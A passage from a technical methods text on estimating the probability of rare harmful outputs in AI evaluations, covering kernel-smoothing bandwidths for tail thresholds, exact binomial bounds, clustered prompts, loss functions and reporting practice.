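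A bandwidth also applies only to the kernel it was computed for. The Epanechnikov kernel, a parabola that ends one bandwidth on either side of its center, has a standard deviation of 0.45 bandwidths, compared with one bandwidth for a normal kernel. In Quintela-del-Río and Estévez-Pérez's example with 100 normal scores, the Altman–Léger rule returns 0.43 for the Epanechnikov kernel. The equivalent bandwidth for a normal kernel is 0.19, so using 0.43 with a normal kernel would more than double the smoothing.

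The main argument against any whole-curve default is that most of the scores, and so most of the MISE, lie far from a rare threshold. With normal scores, such a default causes too much bias in the tail, as in the example with 200 scores, but with skewed scores it can smooth the tail too little. For the outlier shape at n = 120, with the threshold set so that p = 0.001, the interquartile reference rule gives a bandwidth that suits the narrow central spike but is only about an eighth of the width that would minimize the error at the threshold. Smoothing then lowers the MSE there by about 5%, when a bandwidth fitted to the tail could lower it by about 20%.

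## Setting a bandwidth for the tail

To suit a rare threshold t, the bandwidth has to fit the scores near t instead of the whole curve. For a normal kernel, the expansion of the MSE gave the best bandwidth at a single threshold as

h = [f(t)/(√π n f′(t)²)]^(1/3).

The whole-curve formula has the same form, with f and f′² integrated over all thresholds.

For normal scores, the two formulas happen to agree quite well. The whole-curve bandwidth is 1.59 standard deviations times n^(−1/3). The pointwise formula replaces 1.59 with a coefficient that depends on the threshold. This coefficient is smallest, at 1.24, where 8% of scores exceed the threshold, and rises to 1.58 where 1% do and 2.60 where 0.1% do.

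If all the scores follow an exponential distribution, the normal reference rule sets too narrow a bandwidth for the tail. With 300 outputs and p = 0.001, it gives a bandwidth of 0.24 decay lengths, while the best is 0.65, and smoothing lowers the MSE by 11% instead of 19%. With 10,000 outputs, it gives 0.07 instead of 0.31, and smoothing lowers the MSE by 4% instead of 11%.

The pointwise formula oversmooths an exponential tail when the expected count is about 1 or less, which is when an evaluator would most like help.

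### Estimating the pointwise bandwidth from the highest scores

Moriyama considers it obvious that selectors based on the overall error don't suit tail probabilities, and that an evaluator would need at least a criterion weighted toward the tail. The alternative he studies is to estimate the pointwise bandwidth itself. He assumes a power-law tail, P(X > x) ≈ Ax^(−α), for which the formula with a normal kernel reduces to

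h = t × [0.564/(np α(α + 1)²)]^(1/3), with p = At^(−α).

The estimates of A and α come from the r highest scores. The estimate of α is the reciprocal of the average difference between the logarithms of those scores and the logarithm of the next score down. A is then set so that the fitted curve gives a probability of r/n at that next score.

Because this bandwidth changes with the threshold, the estimated probability can increase as the threshold rises. For the five invented scores from the introduction (72, 69, 66, 55 and 20), the smoothed estimate is 1.4% at a threshold of 75 with a bandwidth of 2, but 8.7% at a threshold of 80 with a bandwidth of 10, so the more severe harm appears more likely. An evaluator who reports several thresholds can avoid this by choosing the bandwidth for the most important threshold and using it for all of them.

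Moriyama compared four estimators on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, with samples of 256 and 4,096:

- the smoothed estimate with Altman and Léger's whole-curve bandwidth
- the smoothed estimate with the estimated pointwise bandwidth
- a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the scores above a cut-off
- Hall and Weissman's estimator, which reports the fitted power law At^(−α) directly.

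The table gives typical errors (the square root of the relative MSE) for three of the distributions. The counting column comes from the formula √((1 − p)/(np)), not from the study. The published results are labeled "×100", but they match that formula only without the scaling, so the table treats them as unscaled.

| Tail | n | Expected count | Counting | Smoothed, whole-curve h | Smoothed, pointwise h | Generalized Pareto |
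|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, 1/(1 + x) | 256 | 35 | 16% | 116% | 15% | 79% |
| Power law, 1/(1 + x) | 4,096 | 241 | 6% | 163% | 6% | 90% |
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 256 | 16 | 24% | 23% | 23% | 25% |
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 4,096 | 64 | 12% | 12% | 134% | 13% |
| Stretched exponential, e^(−√x) | 256 | 5 | 44% | 43% | 2,150% | 45% |
| Stretched exponential, e^(−√x) | 4,096 | 11 | 30% | 30% | 17,200% | 31% |

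The pointwise bandwidth works for the power law, where its assumption is correct, but can fail badly for other distributions. With 256 scores from the stretched exponential, the error was 2,150%, so the estimates were around 0.45 when the true probability of exceeding the threshold was about 0.02. The bandwidth was so wide that nearly every score counted as almost half an exceedance.

The correct tail shape doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. In one power-law setting, the true probability was about 10⁻⁵ at n = 256 and 10⁻⁶ at n = 4,096, but the pointwise version gave estimates of about 0.03 and 0.01. Moriyama found that the bandwidth was far too wide even when computed from the true A and α. The expected counts in those two cases are about 0.003 and 0.004, where the formula breaks down. Hall and Weissman's estimator tended to do best in this setting, but it could not be used for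 the exponential-type distributions.

The whole-curve bandwidth fails only on the very heavy tail, presumably because a few enormous scores inflate the measure of spread it starts from. Moriyama concludes that this bandwidth is the most numerically stable of the four when the evaluator can't assume a power law. But in the exponential and stretched exponential rows, it is at most about a percentage point better than counting, so the argument for using it on such tails is that it does little harm, rather than that it helps much.

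The near tie with the generalized Pareto fit in those rows is weak evidence about extrapolation, because the cut-off for the fit was 99% of the threshold and the fitted curve barely had to extend past the cut-off to reach it. In theory, the smoothed estimate with the best bandwidth and the generalized Pareto fit converge at the same rate when both sets of assumptions hold.

### Error criteria restricted to the upper tail

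Adding up the squared error only over thresholds in the upper tail is a compromise between using one threshold and using the whole curve. Sandbichler and Hell (2026), in *The data-driven extreme value distribution*, do this for the upper 5% or 10% of the distribution. They estimate the distribution of the maximum of a block of observations, such as the heaviest rainfall in a year, by smoothing the distribution of single observations and raising it to the power of the block size.

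They find the bandwidth by iteration, starting from the value given by the density rule. At each step they use the smoothed curve at the current bandwidth to estimate the density and slope in the tail, compute the bandwidth that minimizes the restricted error, and move halfway toward it. They stop when the bandwidth changes by less than one part in 10,000. The iteration usually converged in their experiments, but they have no proof that it always does.

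The effect of restricting the criterion can be calculated for an exponential tail, although this calculation does not come from a published study. Suppose a share q of outputs lies above the point where the criterion starts. At a threshold with exceedance probability p, the variance is proportional to p and the squared bias to p². Integrating over all thresholds above the starting point gives terms proportional to q and q²/2. The best bandwidth for the criterion is therefore the best one for the single threshold where p = q/2. For example, a criterion covering the top 5% of outputs gives the right bandwidth for a threshold that 2.5% of outputs exceed.

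With 300 outputs, that bandwidth is 0.33 decay lengths. At p = 0.001 it lowers the MSE by 14%, compared with 19% at the best bandwidth and 11% for the normal reference rule on exponential scores. So the restricted criterion recovers a good part of the lost gain, but for rarer thresholds it tends to smooth too little. In practice, the criterion also has to be estimated from only 15 scores. The companion report *Data driven extreme value distribution estimation* (Sandbichler and Hell, 2026) notes that starting the criterion further out is usually not feasible because too few data remain.

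Their rainfall test used records of short, intense bursts of rain at weather stations in the Austrian Alps. They estimated the 100-year level, which the yearly maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding, from each ten-year window and divided it by the estimate from the station's full record. The table gives the median ratio across windows, with the middle half of the ratios in brackets.

| Method | Five-minute rainfall | Daily rainfall |
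|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, tail-restricted bandwidth | 0.96 (0.88–1.23) | 0.92 (0.74–1.04) |
| Extreme value curve fitted to yearly maxima | 0.92 (0.76–1.30) | 1.06 (0.80–1.31) |
| Weibull curve fitted to all wet days | 0.52 (0.45–0.61) | 1.13 (0.88–1.25) |

For five-minute rainfall, the smoothed method's estimate differed from the reference by more than half in fewer than one in fifty windows, compared with about one in five for the curve fitted to yearly maxima. For daily rainfall, the smoothed method had no clear advantage.

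This is encouraging evidence for smoothing real tails, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bandwidth. Sandbichler and Hell did not run the same estimator with a whole-curve bandwidth, and for the five-minute data they took logarithms first. The 192 windows overlap and come from only six stations. No station had more than 33 years of data, so the 100-year reference is uncertain. The test also measures errors in a level, and errors in a probability at a fixed level can be much larger, because a small shift in the level corresponds to a large change in probability in the tail.

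### Bandwidths that widen where scores are sparse

Instead of choosing one compromise width, the evaluator can give each output its own bandwidth, narrow in the crowded part of the scale and wide in the tail. Janssen, Swanepoel and Veraverbeke, in *Modifying the kernel distribution function estimator towards reduced bias*, divide the bandwidth by the square root of the density at each score. For the exceedance probability the estimate is

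(1/n) Σ K((Xᵢ − t)√f(Xᵢ)/h).

The square root cancels the leading bias term, which lowers the bias from order h² to order h⁴. The density is unknown, so a pilot estimate replaces it, and the pilot's bandwidth has to shrink faster than h. The gain over counting is of order n^(−8/7), compared with n^(−4/3) for a fixed bandwidth. As a share of the total error, the gain shrinks only as n^(−1/7). A fourth-order kernel has the same rate, but here every weight stays between 0 and 1.

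These results hold at a fixed threshold as the sample grows, but the method can do badly far out in the tail. For a normal kernel, Janssen and colleagues suggest h = 0.479 √s n^(−1/7), where s is the smaller of the standard deviation and its interquartile equivalent. They derived this from a criterion that mostly weights the middle of the distribution. With 300 standard normal scores, h is 0.21. The bandwidth is then 0.34 standard deviations for an output at the center, 0.91 for one at two standard deviations, and 3.7 for one at the threshold for p = 0.001. Even with the true density in place of the pilot, numerical integration gives an average estimate of 0.0078, nearly eight times the true value.

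The basic idea is sound, but the bandwidth has to widen at a rate that matches the tail. At a rare threshold, an evaluator would need a much smaller h than the published rule gives, and there is no established way to choose it.

### Transforming the scores first

Transforming the scores and then using a single bandwidth is a simpler way to vary the smoothing. Sandbichler and Hell explain that a fixed bandwidth on the transformed scale T(x) acts on the original scale like a bandwidth proportional to 1/T′(x). When T is the logarithm, that bandwidth is proportional to the score.

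Taking logs turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, as Charpentier and Flachaire (2015) also point out in *Log-transform kernel density estimation of income distribution*. A few enormous scores then no longer dominate the spread, which should prevent the whole-curve bandwidth from failing as it did in the power-law rows of Moriyama's simulation.

Béranger, Duong and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory data analysis for moderate extreme values using non-parametric kernel methods*, used the same transformation to estimate tail densities. On the original scale, a fixed bandwidth tends to produce false bumps where high scores are far apart. After a log transformation, the kernel estimate fitted about as well as a generalized Pareto distribution, and sometimes better. They limit the method to values around and slightly beyond the range of the data, which is also a sensible limit for severity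 scores.

Researchers working on insurance losses have tailored the transformation to the data. In an early version, Buch-Larsen, Nielsen, Guillén and Bolancé (2005) transformed the losses with a fitted distribution function. If the fit is good, this spreads the losses roughly evenly between 0 and 1. A second transformation then gives them a smooth, single-humped shape. *Optimal inverse Beta(3,3) transformation in kernel density estimation* (Bolancé, 2010) uses the Beta(3,3) distribution for this shape, with density 30x²(1 − x)² between 0 and 1. Because the shape is known, the best bandwidth can be calculated directly. The shape is also easy to smooth, because its roughness R is 18% lower than that of a normal distribution with the same variance.

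Alemany, Bolancé and Guillen (2013), in *A nonparametric approach to calculating value-at-risk*, applied the double transformation to the distribution function. Value-at-risk is a loss that only a small, chosen share of losses exceeds. Their bandwidth has an explicit formula and can be adjusted to that share, so it is a pointwise bandwidth in the evaluator's sense. They report that the method estimates extreme quantiles of heavy-tailed losses better than other methods do, and they recommend it for large data sets. But an evaluator with only 300 scores has to rely on the distribution fitted in the first step being right in a region with hardly any data.

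Transformation isn't always an improvement. Sandbichler and Hell advise against it for symmetric data with thin tails. For daily rainfall, taking logs made their bandwidth iteration less reliable, so they left those data alone. They suggest transforming only if the fit on the original scale fails one of three checks:

1. The bandwidth iteration converges.
2. The bandwidth is at least about as wide as the median gap between neighboring scores in the tail.
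3. The estimated density in the tail is smooth, without a separate bump for each score.

A bandwidth that fails the second or third check is mostly just counting, since the smoothed curve still rises in steps.

### A recipe based on the decay length

If the tail is roughly exponential on some scale, the evaluator can set the bandwidth from the decay length. The following recipe applies the exact error calculation for an exponential tail; it does not come from a published study.

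1. Choose a scale on which the tail is roughly exponential, often a log or logit scale.
2. Take the 20 highest scores and use the 21st as their cut-off. The average amount by which the 20 exceed it estimates the decay length.
3. Guess the expected count above the threshold, np.
4. Look up the best bandwidth in decay lengths: 0.74 for an expected count of 0.1, 0.65 for 0.3, 0.52 for 1, 0.41 for 3 and 0.31 for 10.
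5. Multiply it by the estimated decay length.

Suppose the 20 highest of 300 scores exceed their cut-off by 0.8 on average, and the threshold is 2.4, or three decay lengths, above the cut-off. The expected number of scores above the threshold is then about 20e^(−3), or 1.0. The bandwidth is 0.52 × 0.8 = 0.42. Neighboring scores in the middle of the top 20 would be about 0.08 apart, so the bandwidth easily passes the check on gaps.

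The recipe tolerates moderate errors in the estimated decay length. With 20 scores, that estimate has a standard error of about 22%. At an expected count of 1, a bandwidth 22% too wide or too narrow lowers the MSE by 15% instead of 16%. Guessing the expected count too low does more harm than guessing it too high. If the evaluator assumes 1 and the truth is 0.1, smoothing lowers the MSE by 18% instead of 20%. If the truth is 10, smoothing raises the MSE by 3% instead of lowering it by 11%.

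An evaluator who would rather not guess the expected count can use a bandwidth of 0.3 decay lengths. For an exponential tail, this lowers the MSE by 11% to 13% at any expected count up to 10. Above that, the sample contains enough harmful outputs to estimate the count directly, and the gain from smoothing is small.

These figures are for a bandwidth fixed before sampling. If the evaluator instead sets the bandwidth using a decay length estimated from the same sample, unusually high scores raise both the decay length and the estimate of p, so the evaluator smooths most when the estimate is already too high. Taking the decay length from an earlier run or a closely related model avoids this if the two tails fall at a similar rate.

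### The circularity problem

Every method for choosing a tail bandwidth requires some knowledge of the tail that the evaluator is trying to estimate. The pointwise formula contains f(t) and f′(t), and it also contains p once the evaluator assumes a tail shape. In Moriyama's version, the value of p in the formula is At^(−α), which is Hall and Weissman's estimate of the exceedance probability, so the evaluator has to extrapolate to t before smoothing there.

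Moriyama (2021), in *Parametric and nonparametric probability distribution estimators of sample maximum*, faced the same problem when estimating the distribution of the largest of m future observations. An evaluator could use this distribution to estimate the chance that at least one of m future outputs is harmful. In large samples the best bandwidth does not depend on m, so the bandwidth for a single output also works for the maximum. But choosing it still requires an estimate of how fast the tail falls, and Moriyama warns that this estimate substantially affects how quickly the smoothed estimate converges.

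An evaluator who trusts the estimated decay length could skip smoothing and extrapolate. In the example with 300 scores, the top 20 gave an expected count of 1.0, which corresponds to an estimate of one in 300 for p. If the tail is exponential from the cut-off upward, which choosing a good bandwidth also requires us to assume, this estimate has a typical error of about 70% of p, compared with 92% for smoothing at the best bandwidth and 100% for counting.

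Smoothing is still less sensitive than extrapolation to a wrong assumption about the tail. If the estimated decay length in the example is 22% too long, the extrapolated probability is 1.7 times too high, whereas smoothing loses about one percentage point of its gain. An evaluator who knows roughly how fast the tail falls, but doesn't trust the fitted curve all the way to the threshold, can reasonably use that knowledge just to set the bandwidth.

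## Reporting the estimate and testing whether smoothing helped

An invented example shows how much a reported estimate can depend on the bandwidth. An evaluator scores 300 outputs, converts the scores to a logit scale and sets the threshold at 4, which is 0.982 on the judge's original scale from 0 to 1. The six highest scores are 4.3, 3.6, 3.5, 3.1, 2.9 and 2.6, and the other 294 are below 0. The table gives the weight of each high-scoring output at three bandwidths. The last row repeats the calculation with the top output scoring below 0 instead of 4.3.

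| Score | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3.6 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 3.1 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 2.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| **Estimate of p** | **0.0032** | **0.0038** | **0.0056** |
| **Estimate without the 4.3** | **0.0001** | **0.0014** | **0.0035** |

When the sample includes the harmful output, the smoothed estimates stay fairly close to the empirical estimate of 1/300, or 0.0033, and the largest is 1.7 times the smallest. Sampling error is far larger, since the exact 95% interval for p runs from about 0.0001 to 0.018.

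Without the harmful output, the empirical estimate is zero and the three smoothed estimates differ by up to a factor of 36, entirely because of the choice of h. We can't tell from the sample which of them is best. The recipe based on the decay length needs 20 scores from one tail, but only five scores here are near the threshold, with a wide gap below them. The count alone gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 0.01.

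### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses only the number of outputs above the threshold. Its upper end is the value of p at which a count at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the value at which a count at or above the observed one would have that same chance. The interval requires independent outputs but no assumption about the shape of the tail.

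When no output exceeds the threshold, the evaluator needs only an upper bound and can use the whole 5% for it. The chance that n outputs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, as a reminder that an operation with no recorded complications still carries a risk. For 300 harmless outputs the exact bound is 0.0099, and the rule gives 0.01.

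*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to false alarms from detectors of AI-written text, calculates that a bound below 0.001 needs 2,995 trials without a single event. Kaur (2026) reviewed eight test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. If none of them produced a harmful output, the upper bound would be 0.0014. The evaluator must also fix the sample size in advance, because stopping when the results look good invalidates the bound.

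*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating an upper bound as if it were an estimate can distort later calculations. Suppose one model produces no harmful outputs in 300 trials and another produces none in 3,000. Their upper bounds are 0.01 and 0.001, but the tenfold difference reflects only the amount of testing. A smoothed estimate can be useful here as a rough central value if the evaluator reports the bound next to it.

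### Why the usual error bars fail

The most familiar 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with the true success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Even at 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

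The problem is far worse for rare events. With 300 outputs and p = 0.001, 74% of samples contain no harmful output, and in those samples the central-limit interval is the single point zero. Overall, the interval contains p in only 26% of samples. The table compares 95% two-sided intervals for the worked example.

| Method | One harmful output in 300 | None in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | −0.003 to 0.010 | 0 to 0 |
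| Bootstrap of the count | 0 to 0.010 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 0.0006 to 0.019 | 0 to 0.013 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.0008 to 0.018 | 0.0001 to 0.012 |
| Exact | 0.0001 to 0.018 | 0 to 0.012 |

For a rare harm, the exact interval is the safest choice. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves better near 0 and 1, or the Bayesian interval, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary, but their advice suits success rates spread over the whole range. If p is 0.0005, any sample of 300 with a harmful output gives a Wilson interval entirely above p, so the interval contains p only 86% of the time. The Bayesian interval for a sample with no harmful outputs starts at 0.00008, so it misses a true risk of one in 100,000 almost every time. These errors overstate the risk, which is less dangerous than understating it, and the upper ends of the three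 intervals hardly differ. SciPy's *binomtest* function computes the exact and Wilson intervals.

### Bootstrapping a smoothed estimate

To bootstrap a smoothed estimate, the evaluator draws 300 scores with replacement from the original 300, applies the same bandwidth, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The procedure measures how much the estimate varies but can't detect its bias. A smoothed estimate is an average of weights, so with a fixed bandwidth the bootstrap estimates average out to the original estimate, however far that is from the true p.

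Such an interval covers the expected value of the smoothed estimate rather than the quantity the evaluator wants, to use the terms of *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017). *Nonparametric Inference via Bootstrapping the Debiased Estimator* (2017) found that confidence bands for density estimates built this way covered the true curve too rarely in every case tested.

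How much this matters depends on the bandwidth and the expected count. For an exponential tail with an expected count of 100 and a bandwidth of half a decay length, the estimate is on average 13% too high and its standard deviation is 9% of p. A nominal 95% interval contains the true p only about 70% of the time. At the best bandwidth, the bias is much smaller than the standard deviation, so coverage falls mainly when the bandwidth is too wide. In regression, a related problem where bias matters more, *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) calculates that a bandwidth 50% wider than the best one reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to 71.9%.

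One remedy is to use a narrower bandwidth, which gives up some of the reduction in variance. Another is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Hjort and Walker describe a confidence band that does this. For the exceedance probability and a normal kernel, the band's center is the smoothed estimate plus ½h²f̂′(t), where f̂′(t) estimates the density's slope using a second, wider bandwidth. The correction works in large samples, but at a rare threshold the evaluator would have to estimate the slope from a handful of scores.

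Even with the bias corrected, the bootstrap can't draw a harmful output from a small sample that contains none. With the 4.3 removed from the worked example, bootstrapping the smoothed estimate at h = 0.2 gives a one-sided upper limit of about 0.00025, a fortieth of the exact bound. An evaluator should therefore report the exact interval from the raw count even when the main estimate is smoothed.

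### Repeated prompts

All these intervals assume independent outputs, so they are usually too narrow if p describes a population of prompts and the evaluator samples several replies to each one. The usual measure of the lost information is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the replies to one prompt are. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives an effective sample size. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, the same 350 prompts produced 8,830 responses. With ρ = 0.171, the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size about 1,716, so the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

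Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 math problems from a fully scored pool. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were about as wide in both cases, but the share containing the true score fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten.

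Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised coverage from 51% to 85%. This was still well short of 95% because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval to match did better, with coverage of 93% to 98% for the average success rate. With the same correction, coverage fell to 76% for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Qiu did not test rare events.

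Rewordings of a prompt belong in the same cluster as the original. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the replies to them, and finds that treating the replies as independent can inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Near misses can also be clustered, which weakens the case for smoothing. In the worked example, a gap separates the six high scores from the rest. If all six outputs were replies to one unusual prompt, the five near misses would add almost nothing to the harmful output's evidence that this prompt is dangerous. The evaluator would still know little about how common such prompts are.

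With no harmful outputs in the sample, the evaluator can't estimate how strongly harmful outputs cluster. A cautious alternative is to count prompts instead of replies. If none of 30 prompts gives a harmful reply in ten attempts, the exact upper bound on the share of prompts that would do so is 0.095. The probability p that a single reply is harmful can't exceed that share, so 0.095 is also a valid upper bound on p, though it is nearly ten times the bound from 300 independent outputs. A model that lets the risk vary between prompts, such as the beta-binomial, can give a smaller upper bound, but only with an assumption about ρ. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

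### How the choice of loss changes the verdict

Whether smoothing looks worthwhile also depends on how the evaluator scores the errors. Suppose the true p in the worked example is 0.001 and the sample contains no harmful output. The table scores five estimates. The second, (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), adds half a harmful output to the count and ignores the near misses.

| Method | Estimate | Squared error, relative to p² | Error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss |
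|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0 | 1.00 | infinite | infinite |
| Counting plus a half | 0.0017 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Smoothed, h = 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 7.0 |
| Smoothed, h = 0.5 | 0.0014 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Smoothed, h = 1 | 0.0035 | 6.3 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The estimate at h = 1 is six times worse than an estimate of zero by squared error, but infinitely better by the other two measures. The choice of measure also matters in averages over many samples. For an exponential tail, the best bandwidth lowers the MSE by only the 19% calculated earlier, but the average logarithmic error of counting is infinite.

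Any positive estimate beats zero on a logarithmic scale, so that apparent victory is little evidence that smoothing helped. Counting plus a half also avoids zeros, and in this example it beats two of the three smoothed estimates on every measure. It works well here because p happens to be close to 1/n, but at p = 0.000001 it would be more than a thousand times too high. It is still a fairer baseline than plain counting under a logarithmic loss, because beating it shows that the near misses contributed something.

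Logarithmic error is also not a proper score. A score is proper if an evaluator minimizes its expected value by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose the evaluator thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. The average, which is also the chance that the next output is harmful, is 0.00505, but expected squared error on a logarithmic scale is lowest for an estimate of 0.001, about a fifth of that. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, chose the Itakura–Saito loss partly because it is proper. To handle estimates of zero, they adjusted each method's results with a formula that can be fitted only when the true probabilities are known.

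The adjustable loss that Parulekar and Liu propose, the shifted-power Bregman loss, is also proper and needs no such adjustment. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂ it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. Without the shift ε, α = 0 gives squared error up to a constant factor, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally. Multiplying each loss by p^(α−2) before averaging over events of different rarity makes the same relative error count about equally at every p.

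The loss for a zero estimate is finite but depends heavily on ε. The suggested rule of thumb sets ε to the smallest true probability divided by 100 times the largest error factor of interest. With α = 1.5 and p = 0.001, a tenfold error has a weighted loss of about 3. A zero estimate has a loss of about 630 if the largest error factor is 1,000, and about 59 if it is 10. Changing ε can therefore make smoothing look better or worse, so evaluators should fix both ε and α before comparing methods.

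Squared error and one proper loss based on ratios are enough to choose between counting and smoothing. If smoothing has a lower loss only on the ratio-based measure, the evaluator should check whether it also does better than counting with one half added to the count.

### A validation test

An evaluator with a large set of scored outputs can test smoothing directly by drawing small samples from it and checking the estimates against the full set. Qiu used this kind of repeated draw to test intervals. The steps for a planned evaluation of 200 outputs are:

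1. Score at least 10,000 outputs from the model or a close relative, using the same judge and the same kind of prompts as the planned evaluation.
2. Choose thresholds that at least 100 of these outputs exceed. Treat the share above each one in the full run as the true p.
3. Fix the estimators: counting, counting plus a half, and smoothing with the planned bandwidth rule and with half and double its bandwidth.
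4. Draw 10,000 samples of 200 with replacement and apply every estimator to the same samples. If the planned evaluation repeats prompts, draw whole prompts and then replies within them.
5. For each estimator and threshold, record the MSE, the average estimate, the share of estimates below p, and the chosen ratio-based loss.

With 10,000 outputs, the rarest threshold allowed by step 2 is p = 0.01, which gives an expected count of 2 in a sample of 200. If the tail is exponential, the best bandwidth should lower the MSE at that threshold by about 15%. A much smaller gain, or a loss, suggests that the bandwidth rule is poor or that the number of near misses doesn't follow the number of harmful outputs.

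The full run needs at least 100 outputs above the threshold because it has sampling error of its own. For an exponential tail and a bandwidth of half a decay length, the true bias is 13% of p. A full run with 100 outputs above the threshold measures this bias with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 10, the standard error is about 11 points, and the test could easily miss the bias or estimate it at twice its true size. Drawing more samples from the same run doesn't reduce this error.

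Testing at p = 0.001 would require a run of about 100,000 outputs. The evaluator could use fewer by drawing samples of 20 and using the 1% threshold, which gives the same expected count of 0.2 as samples of 200 at p = 0.001. However, this tests the bandwidth rule on less data than it would have in practice, and on a different part of the tail. A model could produce many outputs just below the 1% threshold but none just below the 0.1% threshold.

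Qiu ran into two problems that also apply here. First, drawing without replacement from a small pool makes the estimates look too stable, and ignoring this put predictions of the standard deviation off by 13% to 35%. Step 4 avoids this problem by drawing with replacement. Second, the setup and test data in Qiu's first analysis contained different templates, but many of the templates came from the same original questions, so information leaked between the two sets. An evaluator who uses part of the large run to choose a scale or estimate a decay length should keep all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split.

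### What to report

Developers often omit even the basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials. None gave the information needed to account for clustering. In the Claude 2 model card, for example, Anthropic reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts but had sampled five responses per prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of all responses that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but readers can't work it out from these counts.

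A report that includes a smoothed estimate should give:

- the raw count and the number of outputs, with the threshold and the judge
- the number of distinct prompts, the replies per prompt, and an estimate of ρ or a bound based on prompts
- the exact interval, or the one-sided upper bound if the count is zero
- the smoothed estimate, labeled as such, with the scale and kernel
- the bandwidth and the rule that produced it, both fixed before scoring or, if the rule uses the scores, the rule alone
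- the estimates at half and double that bandwidth
- the result of a validation test, if there was one, with the loss used.

Fixing the bandwidth rule in advance matters because an evaluator who tries several bandwidths can unintentionally choose one that gives a convenient answer. *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2014) examines this problem in economics, where researchers often compare results across bandwidths. If the widest bandwidth tried is three times the narrowest, a nominal 95% interval at the chosen bandwidth can cover the true value only about 80% of the time, even with no bias. The paper's corrected intervals are for other kinds of kernel estimate and don't apply directly to exceedance probabilities.

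For the worked example without the harmful output, if the 300 outputs are single replies to independently drawn prompts, the main result could read: "None of 300 outputs scored above 4 (95% upper bound 0.0099). The smoothed estimate is 0.0014 at a bandwidth of 0.5, which we chose before the run using an earlier model's scores. The estimate is 0.0003 at half that bandwidth and 0.0035 at double."

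## Methods that can reduce the error by more than smoothing

At a rare threshold, smoothing reduces the error by at most as much as sampling about a quarter more outputs would. When the expected count is 1 or less, an evaluator needs a much larger improvement. Extrapolation can provide one, but it requires a stronger assumption about the tail. Importance sampling and sequential sampling focus on outputs that are more likely to be harmful. To estimate the risk of individual prompts, the evaluator can also pool results across prompts.

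### Fitting an exponential tail

The simplest extrapolation takes two quantities from the decay-length recipe for the bandwidth: the cut-off c just below the m highest of n scores, and the estimated decay length ℓ. The estimate of p is then

(m/n) e^(−(t − c)/ℓ).

The factor m/n is the share of scores above the cut-off, and the exponential extends it to the threshold.

If the tail really is exponential, the estimate has two sources of error. The cut-off varies between samples by about ℓ/√m, which adds 1/m to the variance of the logarithm of the estimate. The estimated decay length has a relative error of about 1/√m, and its effect grows with the distance from the cut-off to the threshold, which is about ln(m/np) decay lengths. Together they give the log-estimate a variance of about

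(1 + [ln(m/np)]²)/m.

With m = 20, this is 0.5 at an expected count of 1 and 1.5 at an expected count of 0.1. Counting has relative variances of 1 and 10 at the same expected counts. Large errors look different on a logarithmic scale, so the table converts them to typical errors as a percentage of p. These figures do not come from a published study.

| Expected count | Variance of the log-estimate | Typical error, extrapolation | Typical error, smoothing | Typical error, counting |
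|---|---|---|---|---|
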